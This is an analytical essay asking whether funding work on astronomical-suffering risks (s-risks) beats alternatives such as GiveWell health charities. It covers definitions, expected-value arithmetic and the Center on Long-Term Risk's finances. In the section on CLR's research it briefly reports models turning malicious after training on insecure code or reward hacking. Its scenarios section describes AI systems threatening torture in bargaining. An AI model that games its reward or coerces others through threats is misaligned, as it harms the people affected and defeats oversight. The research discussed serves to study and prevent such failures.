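# Can preventing astronomical suffering be the most good one can do? S-risk reduction weighed against other uses of the same money and effort

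## What s-risks are, and what "the most good" demands

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything in Earth's history. The idea developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, more or less coined the term in 2013, and a few small organizations now work on s-risks.

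Almost everyone agrees that preventing such an outcome would be good. But money and effort spent on it can't go to other good causes, so a harder question is whether preventing s-risks can be the most good a person can do. Max Daniel supposed that his audience had come with this question when he spoke to effective altruists in Boston for the Foundational Research Institute (since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk). His notes for the talk, *S-risks* (2017), offer some first thoughts but no definitive answer.

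No such catastrophe has happened, so the examples are hypothetical. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in its profile *'S-risks'*, sorts them by cause. A powerful actor, such as a dictatorship able to settle space, might inflict suffering on purpose. Suffering might also be a by-product of something else, as it is in factory farming; *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational labor under terrible conditions. Or suffering might occur naturally, if wild animals lived and suffered on many planets. The vast numbers in these scenarios come mostly from space settlement and digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences, if such systems are possible.

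### Two definitions and their troubles

Daniel based his definition on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of risks by scope (how many individuals an event affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. The life of a hen in a battery cage is arguably worse than no life at all, so factory farming ranks higher on severity than a quick death. An s-risk combines severity of that order with cosmic scope. Daniel sets the threshold at an absolute amount of severe suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

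The same organization later adopted a relative threshold. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, revised 2019), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor require suffering that is "significant relative to expected future suffering". They count only the future suffering that present action can affect, because the universe may contain a great deal that nobody on Earth can influence. The two thresholds can give opposite results. Suppose the suffering people can still affect is expected to be a million times all the suffering in Earth's past. An event that added ten times Earth's past suffering would then easily pass the absolute threshold but be negligible under the relative one.

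Neither definition requires that the future be bad overall. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. They class it as an s-risk, even though there are ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. Whether such a future is good depends on the exchange rate w, the number of units of happiness that a moral view requires to outweigh one unit of suffering. If every life in the example is equally intense, the total value is 10^35 − w × 10^25, which stays positive until w passes ten billion. Daniel's notes, in a section updated in 2019, describe a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, where the total turns negative once w passes 3. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would call that universe good, and someone with an exchange rate of 5 would call it bad. No finite w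 can represent the view that no amount of happiness outweighs severe suffering.

Sources disagree about whether all s-risks are existential risks, which Bostrom defined as risks that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* still treats them that way. But Althaus and Gloor count the event with 10^25 unhappy beings as an s-risk and not an existential risk, because it leaves humanity's potential almost intact. They also object that Bostrom's category groups extinction, which ends all human experience, with futures full of torment.

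The absolute definition has a similar fault, because it covers both a near-utopia and a hell in which everyone is tortured all the time. Suppose nearly everyone in an intergalactic civilization thrives, and one person in 100 billion has a headache each year. With enough people and enough time, the headaches would add up to more suffering than has ever existed on Earth, so this civilization would meet the definition too. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it is proportional. A civilization that settles one star system fewer out of 10^20 loses an enormous amount in absolute terms, but too small a share of its potential to count as an existential catastrophe. Daniel's word "severe" excludes the headaches, but it still allows a galaxy of settled worlds that each have about as much misery as Earth has today and far more happiness.

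The relative definition solves that problem but creates another. If an s-risk is by definition a large part of the future suffering that anyone can affect, then people whose main aim is to reduce future suffering will rank s-risks near the top almost automatically, provided there is some way to reduce them. Defenders of the definition regard this as a merit, but it comes close to settling by definition whether s-risks should be a priority. It also leaves out a condition, since the risk must be likely enough as well. Suppose an outcome would involve 10,000 units of suffering and has a one-in-a-million probability, while 100 units are expected from everything else. The outcome is a hundred times the size of the baseline but adds only 0.01 units to expected suffering. If "significant" refers to size, the outcome is an s-risk but may not deserve anyone's attention. If it refers to the contribution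 to expected suffering, an outcome must already be likely enough to count as an s-risk, so the dispute over whether s-risks are likely enough becomes a dispute over whether any exist.

On that second reading, a scenario can stop being an s-risk because people become more worried about an unrelated danger. A scenario that contributes 50 units is significant if other causes contribute 100, but trivial if they contribute 10,000. The relative definition helps identify the outcomes that matter most to someone who wants less suffering, but it is too loose to rank them.

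In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), the s-risk researcher Tobias Baumann defines s-risks by astronomical amounts of total suffering on an unprecedented scale. Mat Rozas argues in *Review of the book* that this absolute threshold is both too strict and too lax. He objects that the rise of industrial animal farming would not have counted as an s-risk come true, and that nobody can tell at what point a harm becomes large enough. He adds that, because the definition sums suffering across everyone, a universe full of beings whose lives are superb except for a few minutes of very mild discomfort would be a very serious s-risk. One could instead use average well-being or the number of lives that contain more bad than good, though Rozas concedes that these measures also have unpalatable implications.

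He proposes calling any possible future with "substantial amounts of suffering" an s-risk. That definition would include factory farming, but the term would then no longer help people choosing between causes to distinguish work for farmed animals today from work against cosmic catastrophes in the future.

Much of the apparent disagreement about how likely s-risks are comes from these differences, so a probability means little unless its author says which outcomes it covers. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that a much larger future would contain some suffering on a large scale, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen. But it guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing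 s-risks* now grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction.

### What effective altruists ask of a cause

Opportunity cost is the good that the best alternative use of the same money or time would have done. If a town can spend $10,000 either on repairing a well or on training a nurse, the opportunity cost of repairing the well is the good the nurse would have done. 80,000 Hours points out that people who refuse to compare problems still end up favoring some over others, only with less thought. It estimates that additional work on the most pressing problems has 100 to 1,000 times the expected value of additional work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries, but admits that its ranking of problems is surely wrong in some respects.

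The comparison concerns marginal value, the good done by the next dollar or worker, which can differ greatly from a cause's average or total importance. Suppose ten vaccination vans reach 20,000 children in a district, an average of 2,000 each, but the first vans went to the crowded towns and the tenth reached only 50 children. A donor who offers an eleventh van should expect it to reach about 50 more children at best, rather than the average of 2,000.

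When outcomes are uncertain, effective altruists usually compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A project with a one in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, so it beats a project that will certainly save three. Many people accept this reasoning until the probabilities become tiny. If an outcome is bad enough, even a one in a trillion trillion chance of it can outweigh any sure benefit. Philosophers call accepting this conclusion "fanaticism". Rozas accuses Baumann of accepting fanaticism, but by Rozas's own account, Baumann's book puts the probability of s-risks at no less than one in 1,000, which is not tiny.

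Daniel anticipated the same charge and denied that his argument was a version of Pascal's wager, which holds that hell is so bad that one should take precautions against it however unlikely it is. He says Pascal relied on one arbitrarily chosen set of ancient books, whereas the case for s-risks draws on general evidence about where technology may lead. This answers the complaint that the fear is arbitrary, but donors also need to know whether a donation would change the odds by more than a minute amount, and Daniel's reply doesn't show that it would.

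Effective altruists compare causes by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Benjamin Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* describes looking for problems that are big, neglected and solvable, because an extra person has the greatest impact on them. Scale is how much is at stake, neglectedness is how little others already do, and tractability, or solvability, is how far added effort helps. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* measures tractability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. Doubling them might remove 10 to 100 percent of the damage from an easy problem and perhaps 1 percent from a hard one.

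Because doubling the resources costs as much as everyone spends already, the factors combine into a rough estimate:

good per extra dollar ≈ (scale × share solved by a doubling) ÷ current spending

Suppose, with invented figures, that one problem causes a million units of harm and attracts $10 million a year, and that doubling this funding would solve 10 percent of the problem. An extra dollar would then prevent 0.01 units of harm. A second problem causes a hundred times as much harm but attracts $1 billion a year, and doubling its funding would solve only 1 percent of it. An extra dollar there would prevent 0.001 units, so a dollar spent on the smaller problem prevents ten times as much harm.

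In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on reducing s-risks, which makes the cause extremely neglected by head count. That count may overstate the neglect because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk notes in its guide, people who try to calm political polarization for other reasons may also reduce s-risks. Neglect alone has not made s-risks a top priority for 80,000 Hours. It marks its s-risk profile "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer high-impact openings in the area, and its website currently lists s-risks under "emerging priorities", separate from core problems such as engineered pandemics and factory farming.

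### Why "the worst risk" is not enough

Daniel set out a deliberately flawed argument to show what a case for s-risks must avoid. Its premises are that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks and that s-risks are the worst risks, and its conclusion is that the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. He added that he was not accusing anyone of having made this argument.

The second premise is true by definition for anyone who defines s-risks as having the greatest scope and severity. The problem is with the first premise, because scope and severity describe only how bad an outcome would be, not how probable it is, whether anyone can prevent it, or how many people are already trying. If s-risks had a probability of zero, or if nothing could reduce them, working on them would achieve nothing, however bad the outcome. Daniel allows that someone might read the first premise as a value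 judgment, a special duty to avert the worst possible outcomes whatever one expects to happen. He thinks values can give substantial or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks, but he doubts that values alone could make this argument work.

People can make the same mistake with ordinary numbers. Animal Ethics' *How do we determine which problems deserve priority?* compares a problem that has 900,000 victims with another that has 500,000, all equally badly off. The first problem is worse, but if the most anyone can do is help 400,000 victims of the first or 450,000 of the second, the effort should go to the second.

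A sound argument has to compare what the money changes. A donation to s-risk work does the most good only if

Δp × S × w > A

where Δp is the fall in the probability of the outcome per dollar, S is the amount of suffering in that outcome, w is the exchange rate, and A is the good that the best alternative does per dollar, in units of happiness. If the work would make the outcome milder instead of less likely, the fall in expected suffering takes the place of Δp × S.

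Suppose, using invented figures, that an s-risk would involve 10^15 years of severe suffering and that a $1 million donation lowers its probability by one in a trillion. The donation prevents 1,000 years of suffering in expectation, or 0.001 years per dollar. A charity that prevents one year of equally severe suffering for $500 prevents 0.002 years per dollar, twice as much. If the donation instead lowered the probability by ten in a trillion, it would prevent five times as much expected suffering per dollar as the charity, but nobody has a way to measure the difference between those two probabilities.

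The exchange rate doesn't affect the comparison in that example, because both options reduce suffering and w multiplies both sides. If the rival instead creates one happy year for every $500, s-risk work at the original odds comes out ahead for anyone whose w exceeds 2. A strongly suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, therefore strengthens the case for s-risk work against only some alternatives.

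Δp is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. It includes only what would not have happened without the donation, which evaluators call additionality. If another funder would have paid for the same research anyway, the donation's effect is whatever that funder does with the money instead. Δp can also be negative, because an intervention may backfire. Some philosophers think people often have no adequate basis for judging even whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad, a problem called cluelessness. Someone in that position can't put a usable value on the left side of the inequality, however large S may be.

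### Baumann's three premises

Each part of the test corresponds to something that supporters of s-risk work must believe. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, rests the case on a combination of three premises:

1. Longtermism: efforts to do good should go toward improving the very long-run future, rather than toward helping people who live now or will live soon.
2. Suffering focus: avoiding severe suffering, or other harm on a large scale, should have priority over goals such as a flourishing future for humanity.
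3. Worst-case focus: efforts to prevent especially bad outcomes lower expected long-run suffering more than other efforts do.

Under longtermism, distant suffering counts toward S. Longtermism also depends on a claim about Δp, that people today can change the distant future in a direction they can foresee. They have a better chance if the world is heading for a lock-in, a state that then persists for a very long time, because they would need to foresee only what leads into it. The suffering focus depends partly on w and partly on empirical questions. Baumann argues that even someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally has to ask how much suffering the next dollar could prevent and how much happiness it could create, and that the total amounts of each in the future don't settle this. The worst-case focus is a separate choice about which futures to target, since a person could accept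 the first two premises and still work to make moderately bad futures less bad.

Baumann treats all three as matters of degree and finds each "plausible, but not unassailable". He endorses moderate versions and rejects strong ones, so he finds the case for giving s-risks moderate priority convincing. He thinks further work on them is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". He also argues that some projects make part of the debate moot. A better political system, for example, would be good in many possible futures and on many moral views.

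An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If s-risk work were a thousand times better than the alternatives, it would still be better even if its supporters had overestimated Δp a hundredfold. A threefold advantage, which is consistent with Baumann's verdict, would disappear with a much smaller error, or if the grant went to an organization that had little use for more money.

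## What money given to s-risk reduction buys today

In December 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) asked donors for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. CLR is a London charity and the larger of the two that 80,000 Hours lists as key organizations working on s-risks.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to spend donations on one to three researchers who run experiments on AI models, one strategy researcher, a community coordinator, and computing time (*Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, 2025). The donations would also help it keep 12 months' spending in reserve.

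According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024), staff cost £856,649 in 2024 for an average of 17 people, or about £50,000 each. At that rate, and with four dollars to three pounds, three to five new people would cost roughly $200,000 to $340,000 a year. The rest could go to computing and reserves.

### What CLR has produced

Most of CLR's research aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing suffering by becoming malicious or fighting one another. Its experiments concern the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. In 2025, CLR staff and outside colleagues described an effect they named emergent misalignment. A model trained further on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave maliciously in unrelated situations. CLR then showed that training on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws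 in its scoring system, can have the same effect. In a further case study, the effect appeared even when the training data contained no misaligned behavior.

CLR also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. Trainers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, so the model learns to associate the behavior with the instruction and shows less of it when the instruction is removed. In concurrent and later work, the AI company Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that follows from it. Other researchers evidently find CLR's experiments useful, but since some of Anthropic's work was concurrent, the remedy might well have appeared without CLR.

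The conceptual research concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. In 2025, CLR started drafting policies that would make AI companies' systems more likely to use these improvements, and it studied when such policies might have the opposite effect. It also wrote guidance on avoiding mistakes in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices. Much of CLR's strategy work is unpublished, so donors can't judge it.

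The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had planned to turn its draft policies into practical requests to AI companies during 2026. It held a workshop on them in February, where outside participants stressed that the ideas needed more conceptual groundwork, and in April it published a new research agenda. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions no company that has adopted a proposal, and it attributes slow progress to "very limited capacity". CLR's experimental team did more in the same months, putting out five publications, some with outside collaborators, and mentoring 15 people on three projects.

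Hiring has gone more slowly than planned in the appeal. One researcher joined the experimental team in June 2026, but another had been on sabbatical since May and may take a permanent post elsewhere. The update names no new strategy researcher or community coordinator. CLR's executive director stepped down in January 2025, and its research director left that August.

Some of the money pays for training. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took four summer research fellows in 2025, one of whom it then hired, and eight in 2026. CLR's *2023 Fundraiser* reports that former fellows had moved on to other longtermist organizations, such as Redwood Research and Rethink Priorities. Their work there may do a lot of good, but a donor who cares only about s-risks can't count all of it.

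### Whether more money would change anything

The Charity Commission's public entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, gives the charity's income and spending up to 2024. The 2025 figures are plans from the charity's *2025 Budget* (2025).

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |
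| 2025 (budget) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million |

The apparent cut in 2025 comes mostly from accounting differences and lower rent. The budget leaves out depreciation and the grants that CLR makes from a separate fund, and without those items the 2024 figure would be £1.94 million. CLR also gave up an expensive office. It spent £602,000 on rent and maintenance in 2024 and budgeted £153,000 for its office in 2025, a saving slightly larger than the rest of the apparent cut. Planned spending on employees hardly changed.

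Newer figures are scarce. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) updated its *Transparency* (2026) page in October 2026, but the latest financial document listed there is the 2025 budget. CLR filed its 2024 accounts on October 31, 2025, so audited figures for 2025 may not appear until the end of October 2026.

It's also unclear how much the appeal raised. The Center on Long-Term Risk's donation page, *CLR Fundraiser 2025* (2025), at one point showed $20,012, or 5 percent of the goal. A later version lists two gifts, one of $20,000 and one of €10, under the words "Successfully completed!" Donors could also give through other platforms, and foundations may have made grants directly, so the total could be much higher.

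CLR was not short of cash when it last published accounts. At the end of 2024 it held £2.5 million in unrestricted reserves, enough for about 20 months at its 2025 rate of spending, and it budgeted for a surplus of nearly £480,000 in 2025. Its appeal for funds still makes sense, because a charity that wants to grow and end the year with 12 months' spending in reserve must keep raising money. But a new donation may first add to CLR's reserves rather than pay for another researcher.

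Money may not have been the main limit on hiring either. In 2024, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received about 92 percent of the income in the middle projection of its *CLR Budget 2024* (2024), but spent only about 68 percent of the projected amount on staff. If suitable people are hard to find, an additional dollar does less than CLR's average dollar.

A private donation to CLR may also add less than its full amount to CLR's budget, because an institutional funder might otherwise have given the money. Grants made up 92 percent of CLR's donations in 2024, and its institutional funders include Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit with ties to CLR, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

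The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) works on a much smaller scale. In a post for an online fundraising week, CRS (2025) put its past budgets at around $125,000 a year and its next one at $200,000 or more. It had $75,000 in reserve. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025) explains that $100,000 would let CRS keep its key staff, while $200,000 would support the equivalent of three full-time people and a larger fellowship program.

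CRS can run on so little money because several of its seven members work part-time and Tobias Baumann, its co-founder, takes no regular salary. It mostly produces books and essays on s-risks and the ethics of suffering. In 2025 it published essays on how to reduce suffering when long-run effects are unknown, and Magnus Vinding, another member, finished a draft of a book on the personal side of such work. Its effect is harder to see than its cost, because its essays influence the future only if they change what other people value or work on.

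Baumann also sits on CLR's board of trustees, as does Max Daniel, whose talk made an early case for s-risk work. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but much of what donors can read about the value of this work comes from people connected to the charities that would receive the money.

### Three routes to an s-risk

Researchers call an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a by-product, agential if someone inflicts it on purpose, and natural if it occurs without any agent. In its beginner's guide, CLR describes how each might come about.

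An incidental s-risk, in which nobody wants the suffering, might begin with research. Suppose a future civilization wants to know how other intelligent species might behave before it meets any, so it simulates evolution on many planets. If the simulations are detailed enough, the animals in them may be conscious and suffer from hunger, disease and predation as wild animals do. The civilization leaves the suffering in because removing it would make the results less accurate or take effort. With invented figures, a million simulations of a trillion animals each would contain a million trillion lives.

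This route depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which is philosophically controversial, and on how hard it would be to design minds that don't. If it turned out to be easy, civilizations would probably avoid some of these outcomes without help from today's donors, according to CLR's guide.

A sadistic dictator is the obvious cause of an agential s-risk, but an agent that doesn't enjoy cruelty might also use suffering as a threat. For example, two powerful AI systems that want the same resources might each threaten to torture beings the other cares about. If each wrongly expects the other to give in, both may carry out their threats, even though both would have preferred a deal.

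A safe Pareto improvement could prevent this. The two systems would agree in advance to treat some harmless event as if it were the torture, then bargain exactly as before, so whoever would have won still wins. If the bargaining fails, they carry out the harmless substitute and nobody suffers. But both sides have to trust the arrangement, and a system already committed to the original threat may be unable to accept it.

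An AI system could also come to favor suffering by mistake. OpenAI once meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could, with trivial consequences. CLR's guide concludes from this case that a single error could make an AI trained to care about suffering seek more of it, a risk that an AI with an unrelated goal does not share.

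One example of a natural s-risk would be animals on a million planets that, like most wild animals on Earth, have no medicine or reliable food. A spacefaring civilization could one day help them, but it might not care, might prefer to leave nature undisturbed, or might fear making matters worse. Efforts to prevent a natural s-risk can also backfire, because a civilization that spreads through space to help can create new suffering. CLR's guide therefore recommends making future people more willing to help if they settle space anyway, rather than making settlement more likely.

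CLR's $400,000 would go mostly toward agential risks from AI. Its experiments on personas concern malicious systems, and its bargaining research concerns threats. CRS works on a wider range of risks, including the spread of factory farms or wildlife into space, but it has far fewer people.

### How likely s-risks are

Each of these scenarios may seem improbable, but it is more likely that at least one of them happens than that any particular one does. If there were ten independent scenarios, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one s-risk would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent.

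Most routes require space settlement, digital minds, or both, so they are not independent. This matters less than one might expect. Suppose all ten need space settlement, which has a 20 percent chance, and each then has a 5 percent chance of occurring. Each route has a 1 percent probability overall, and the chance that at least one occurs is about 8 percent.

The 1 percent estimate is much more doubtful. If a route requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the route has a probability of one in 10,000. Ten such routes add up to about one in 1,000. A long list of scenarios is therefore good evidence only if some are individually plausible.

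History gives some reason to take s-risks seriously. People have killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat every year since 1970, and the number reached about 70 billion by 2020. Technology made this possible, and most of the people involved didn't intend to cause suffering. But factory farming is not an s-risk on most definitions, and we can't infer from one precedent on one planet how often technology leads to suffering on a vastly larger scale. CLR's guide also gives two reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering.

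Daniel's claim that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI is compatible with the much lower guess from 80,000 Hours, which concerned only futures worse than extinction. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and there is a 4 percent chance of a future with vastly more suffering than Earth has ever known. Suppose also that only one in 40 of those futures is worse than extinction, because most of them also contain a great deal of happiness. Daniel and 80,000 Hours would then both be right, because the chance of an s-risk would be 4 percent and the chance of a future worse than extinction would be 0.1 percent.

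Few published estimates of how likely s-risks are exist, apart from the minimum of one in 1,000 that Rozas attributes to Baumann's book. There are no records of past s-risks from which to calculate a rate, so any estimate can only reflect its author's judgment about the scenarios. Two careful people could differ by a factor of 100 without either having made a detectable mistake. 80,000 Hours gives no number and says it doesn't know how likely s-risks are.

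### How neglected the work is

In 2022, 80,000 Hours put the whole field at 50 people at most. CLR's average staff of 17 in 2024 and CRS's seven members in 2025 would make up about half of that number. Together the two charities planned to spend, or usually spent, a little over $2 million a year, which is less than most problems of comparable potential size receive.

Although few people work on reducing s-risks, 80,000 Hours recommends the cause only "sometimes", and it thinks people should understand the area well before they try to achieve anything substantial in it. Neglect can mean that the best opportunities are still available, or that there are few good ones.

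Baumann adds that a count of today's workers leaves out future effort. Most s-risks, if they ever occur, lie far ahead, and people may devote much more attention to them as the technology gets closer. Suppose 50 people work on s-risks for the next 20 years and 5,000 people work on them for the 20 years after that. Today's researchers would then contribute 1,000 of the 101,000 total working years, or about 1 percent. The later researchers would also know more about the technology, so they might quickly rediscover whatever today's researchers had found.

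This objection is weaker if an irreversible step comes soon. CLR concentrates on AI partly because the first very powerful systems might lock in their goals before a larger field exists. Early researchers might also decide what later ones work on, and so influence far more than 1 percent of the effort. The cause is therefore less neglected than the head count suggests, but how much less depends on when the important decisions are made and who makes them.

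### From grant to result

A grant for research reduces an s-risk only if several things happen in turn. The researchers must find something useful. AI developers, or whoever else has the power, must adopt it. What they adopt must make the bad outcome less likely. And the result must be one that would not have come about without the grant. The expected fall in probability is the product:

fall in probability = chance of a useful finding × chance of adoption × effect if adopted × additionality

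The table works this out for a $400,000 grant. All the figures are invented, and each high value is ten times the low one.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a useful finding | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption | 1% | 10% |
| Fall in the probability of an s-risk if adopted | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 10% | 100% |
| Product | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |

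If the s-risk would involve 10^15 years of severe suffering, the grant prevents 10 years of suffering in expectation with all the low values and 100,000 years with all the high ones. The imaginary charity that prevents a year of equally severe suffering for $500 would prevent 800 years with the same money. The grant prevents more than that only if at least two steps have their high values, since one high value brings it to 100 years and two bring it to 1,000.

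Independent errors would partly cancel, so the true total would rarely lie near either end of the range. But people who are optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the others, and then the errors compound.

Different assumptions could decide the question for either side. If someone puts the risk at one in 1,000 and thinks an adopted finding would remove 1 percent of it, the third factor becomes one in 100,000. The grant would then prevent 100,000 years of suffering even with the other factors at their low values. A critic could reply that 10^15 years is far too high, or that nobody has shown that any finding would remove 1 percent of an s-risk.

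Other researchers use findings from CLR's experiments, so 10 percent may be too low for the first step in that part of its work. They have not yet adopted its bargaining research. Additionality is uncertain because Anthropic worked on inoculation prompting at the same time, and large funders might have paid for CLR's work anyway. The effect on the outcome is the least certain step. An experiment can show that a training method makes today's models less malicious, but not whether the method would still matter in a system powerful enough to cause an s-risk.

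The effect could even be negative. If an adopted finding has a 60 percent chance of lowering the probability of an s-risk by one in 100 million and a 40 percent chance of raising it by as much, four-fifths of the expected benefit disappears, and at 50 percent each way all of it does. CLR takes this possibility seriously enough that its appeal includes a strategy post whose work would include determining when CLR's own projects would be safe to carry out and how they might backfire.

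Neither charity's appeal contains a cost-effectiveness estimate, and there seems to be no published figure for how much suffering a dollar given to s-risk work prevents. People in the field have reasons for not offering one. CLR's trustees list uncertainty about the best research directions among the charity's main risks, because the path from research to impact is so complex. CLR's guide adds that human societies and AI systems are too complicated to model more than roughly. Much of the work is also meant to help later people act against dangers that nobody has identified yet, so any estimate would depend on guesses about what those people will do.

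## Giving to global health charities instead

Unlike s-risk work, several global health programs have published estimates of how much good a dollar does, and these draw on controlled trials. A donor can think that future people matter just as much and still prefer these programs. The donor may doubt that anyone can foresee a grant's effects on the far future well enough to weigh them against saving children who would otherwise die in the next few years.

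### What $400,000 buys

GiveWell, an American nonprofit, searches for the programs that save or improve the most lives per dollar. The cost estimates below come from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, and are averages for grants that GiveWell directed from 2022 to 2024. The last column divides $400,000 by each cost.

| Program | Charity | Cost per life saved | Lives for $400,000 |
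|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $3,500 | 114 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | Malaria Consortium | $4,000 | 100 |
| Cash incentives for infant vaccination in northern Nigeria | New Incentives | $4,500 | 89 |
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $5,500 | 73 |

The malaria medicine costs about $7 per child. Saving a life costs far more because most children who take the medicine would have survived without it. At that price, GiveWell's estimate implies that treating about 570 children prevents one death.

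GiveWell rates the evidence "exceptionally strong" for three of the programs but only "very strong" for vitamin A, the cheapest, where results vary by study. GiveWell (2026) has strong evidence that the seasonal malaria drugs work in West Africa but is still gathering it for eastern and southern Africa. Costs also differ within West Africa. GiveWell (2021), a methods page since updated, describes two March 2024 grants for the same malaria program, one at about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and the other at $6,500 in Togo.

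GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and warns readers not to take them literally. The figures depend on moral judgments, such as how to weigh a higher income against a death averted, and on guesses about whether a program works as well in practice as it did in trials.

The next $400,000 will probably save fewer lives than past averages suggest. According to *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell's grants should exceed $1 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, and the best opportunities reach full funding first. GiveWell measures cost-effectiveness against a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people, and in 2026 it lowered its minimum from eight times that benchmark to six.

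A cost of $5,000 per life is toward the expensive end of the table, which allows for some of this decline. At that cost, $400,000 would save 80 lives. GiveWell directed $427 million in the year to January 2026 and expects it to save 86,000 lives, which is also about $5,000 per life, although some of that money had aims other than preventing deaths.

If each child gains 50 healthy years, saving 80 lives adds 4,000 healthy years. The total is the same at the minimum standard for health grants in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), which is one year of healthy life saved for every $100.

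Additionality matters here too. If someone gives $50 to the vitamin A program, GiveWell may move $50 of its own funding from that program to malaria nets. The donor has then in effect paid for nets, which save a little under two-thirds as many lives per dollar at the average costs above. A donor to CLR can't be as confident about where displaced money would go.

### What the s-risk grant would have to achieve

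The test in the first section compared Δp × S × w with the good that the alternative does. For the whole grant, the alternative is now worth 4,000 healthy years. Suppose the s-risk would involve 10^12 years of severe suffering, and treat preventing one such year as equal in value to adding one healthy year, so that w is 1. The grant then has to lower the probability by

4,000 ÷ 10^12 = 4 in a billion

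Someone who thinks a year of severe suffering is 100 times as bad as a healthy year is good would need only 4 in 100 billion. The size of the catastrophe makes a much bigger difference:

| Severe suffering at stake | Fall in probability needed to match 4,000 healthy years |
|---|---|
| 10^12 years | 4 in a billion |
| 10^15 years | 4 in a trillion |
| 10^20 years | 4 in 100 quadrillion |

The first row assumes a modest amount of suffering for an s-risk, equal to a billion beings suffering for 1,000 years. Even so, on the invented figures in the last section, the grant would fall short of the health charities. Its most optimistic version lowered the probability by 1 in 10 billion, a fortieth of what the row requires. With 10^15 years of suffering at stake, the grant would match the health charities if at least three of its four steps took their high values.

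Large stakes alone don't show that s-risk work does more good than global health charities. The table shows how small a fall in risk would be enough to favor the research grant, but not whether the grant would cause one. We can work out the tiny odds of winning a lottery from the number of tickets, but there is nothing similar to count for a research grant. The grant could also raise the risk, and larger stakes would make that worse. Its supporters therefore need a separate reason to expect it to lower the risk, even before they consider whether anyone should act on chances this small.

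### Why the far future might come first

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave the best-known argument that such reasons exist. In 2021 they defended strong longtermism, the view that what people ought to do in today's most important choices depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future.

The argument rests on the moral claim that a person's welfare doesn't matter less because that person lives later, and on the premise that people alive now and in the coming decades are probably a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. A third premise is that some states of the world, once entered, last for a very long time, and that people today may be able to make the world more likely to enter a good one than a bad one. If they can, even a small shift in probability affects so many lives that it outweighs almost anything they could do for the present.

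Suppose Earth remains habitable for 500 million years and always has ten billion people, who each live for a century. That makes 5 × 10^16 lives. An action that raised the chance of this future by one in a trillion would be worth 50,000 lives in expectation, compared with 80 for the health grant.

People who give to health charities can accept the moral premise and the large numbers. They mostly object to the practical step, and the record of forecasting gives them some support. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes that experts often predict political and economic events badly, and that their accuracy falls the further ahead they look. In one well-known set of expert forecasts, accuracy had fallen toward chance after five years but was still above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead, so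 nobody can measure forecasting accuracy over the periods that matter to longtermists.

### How an effect washes out

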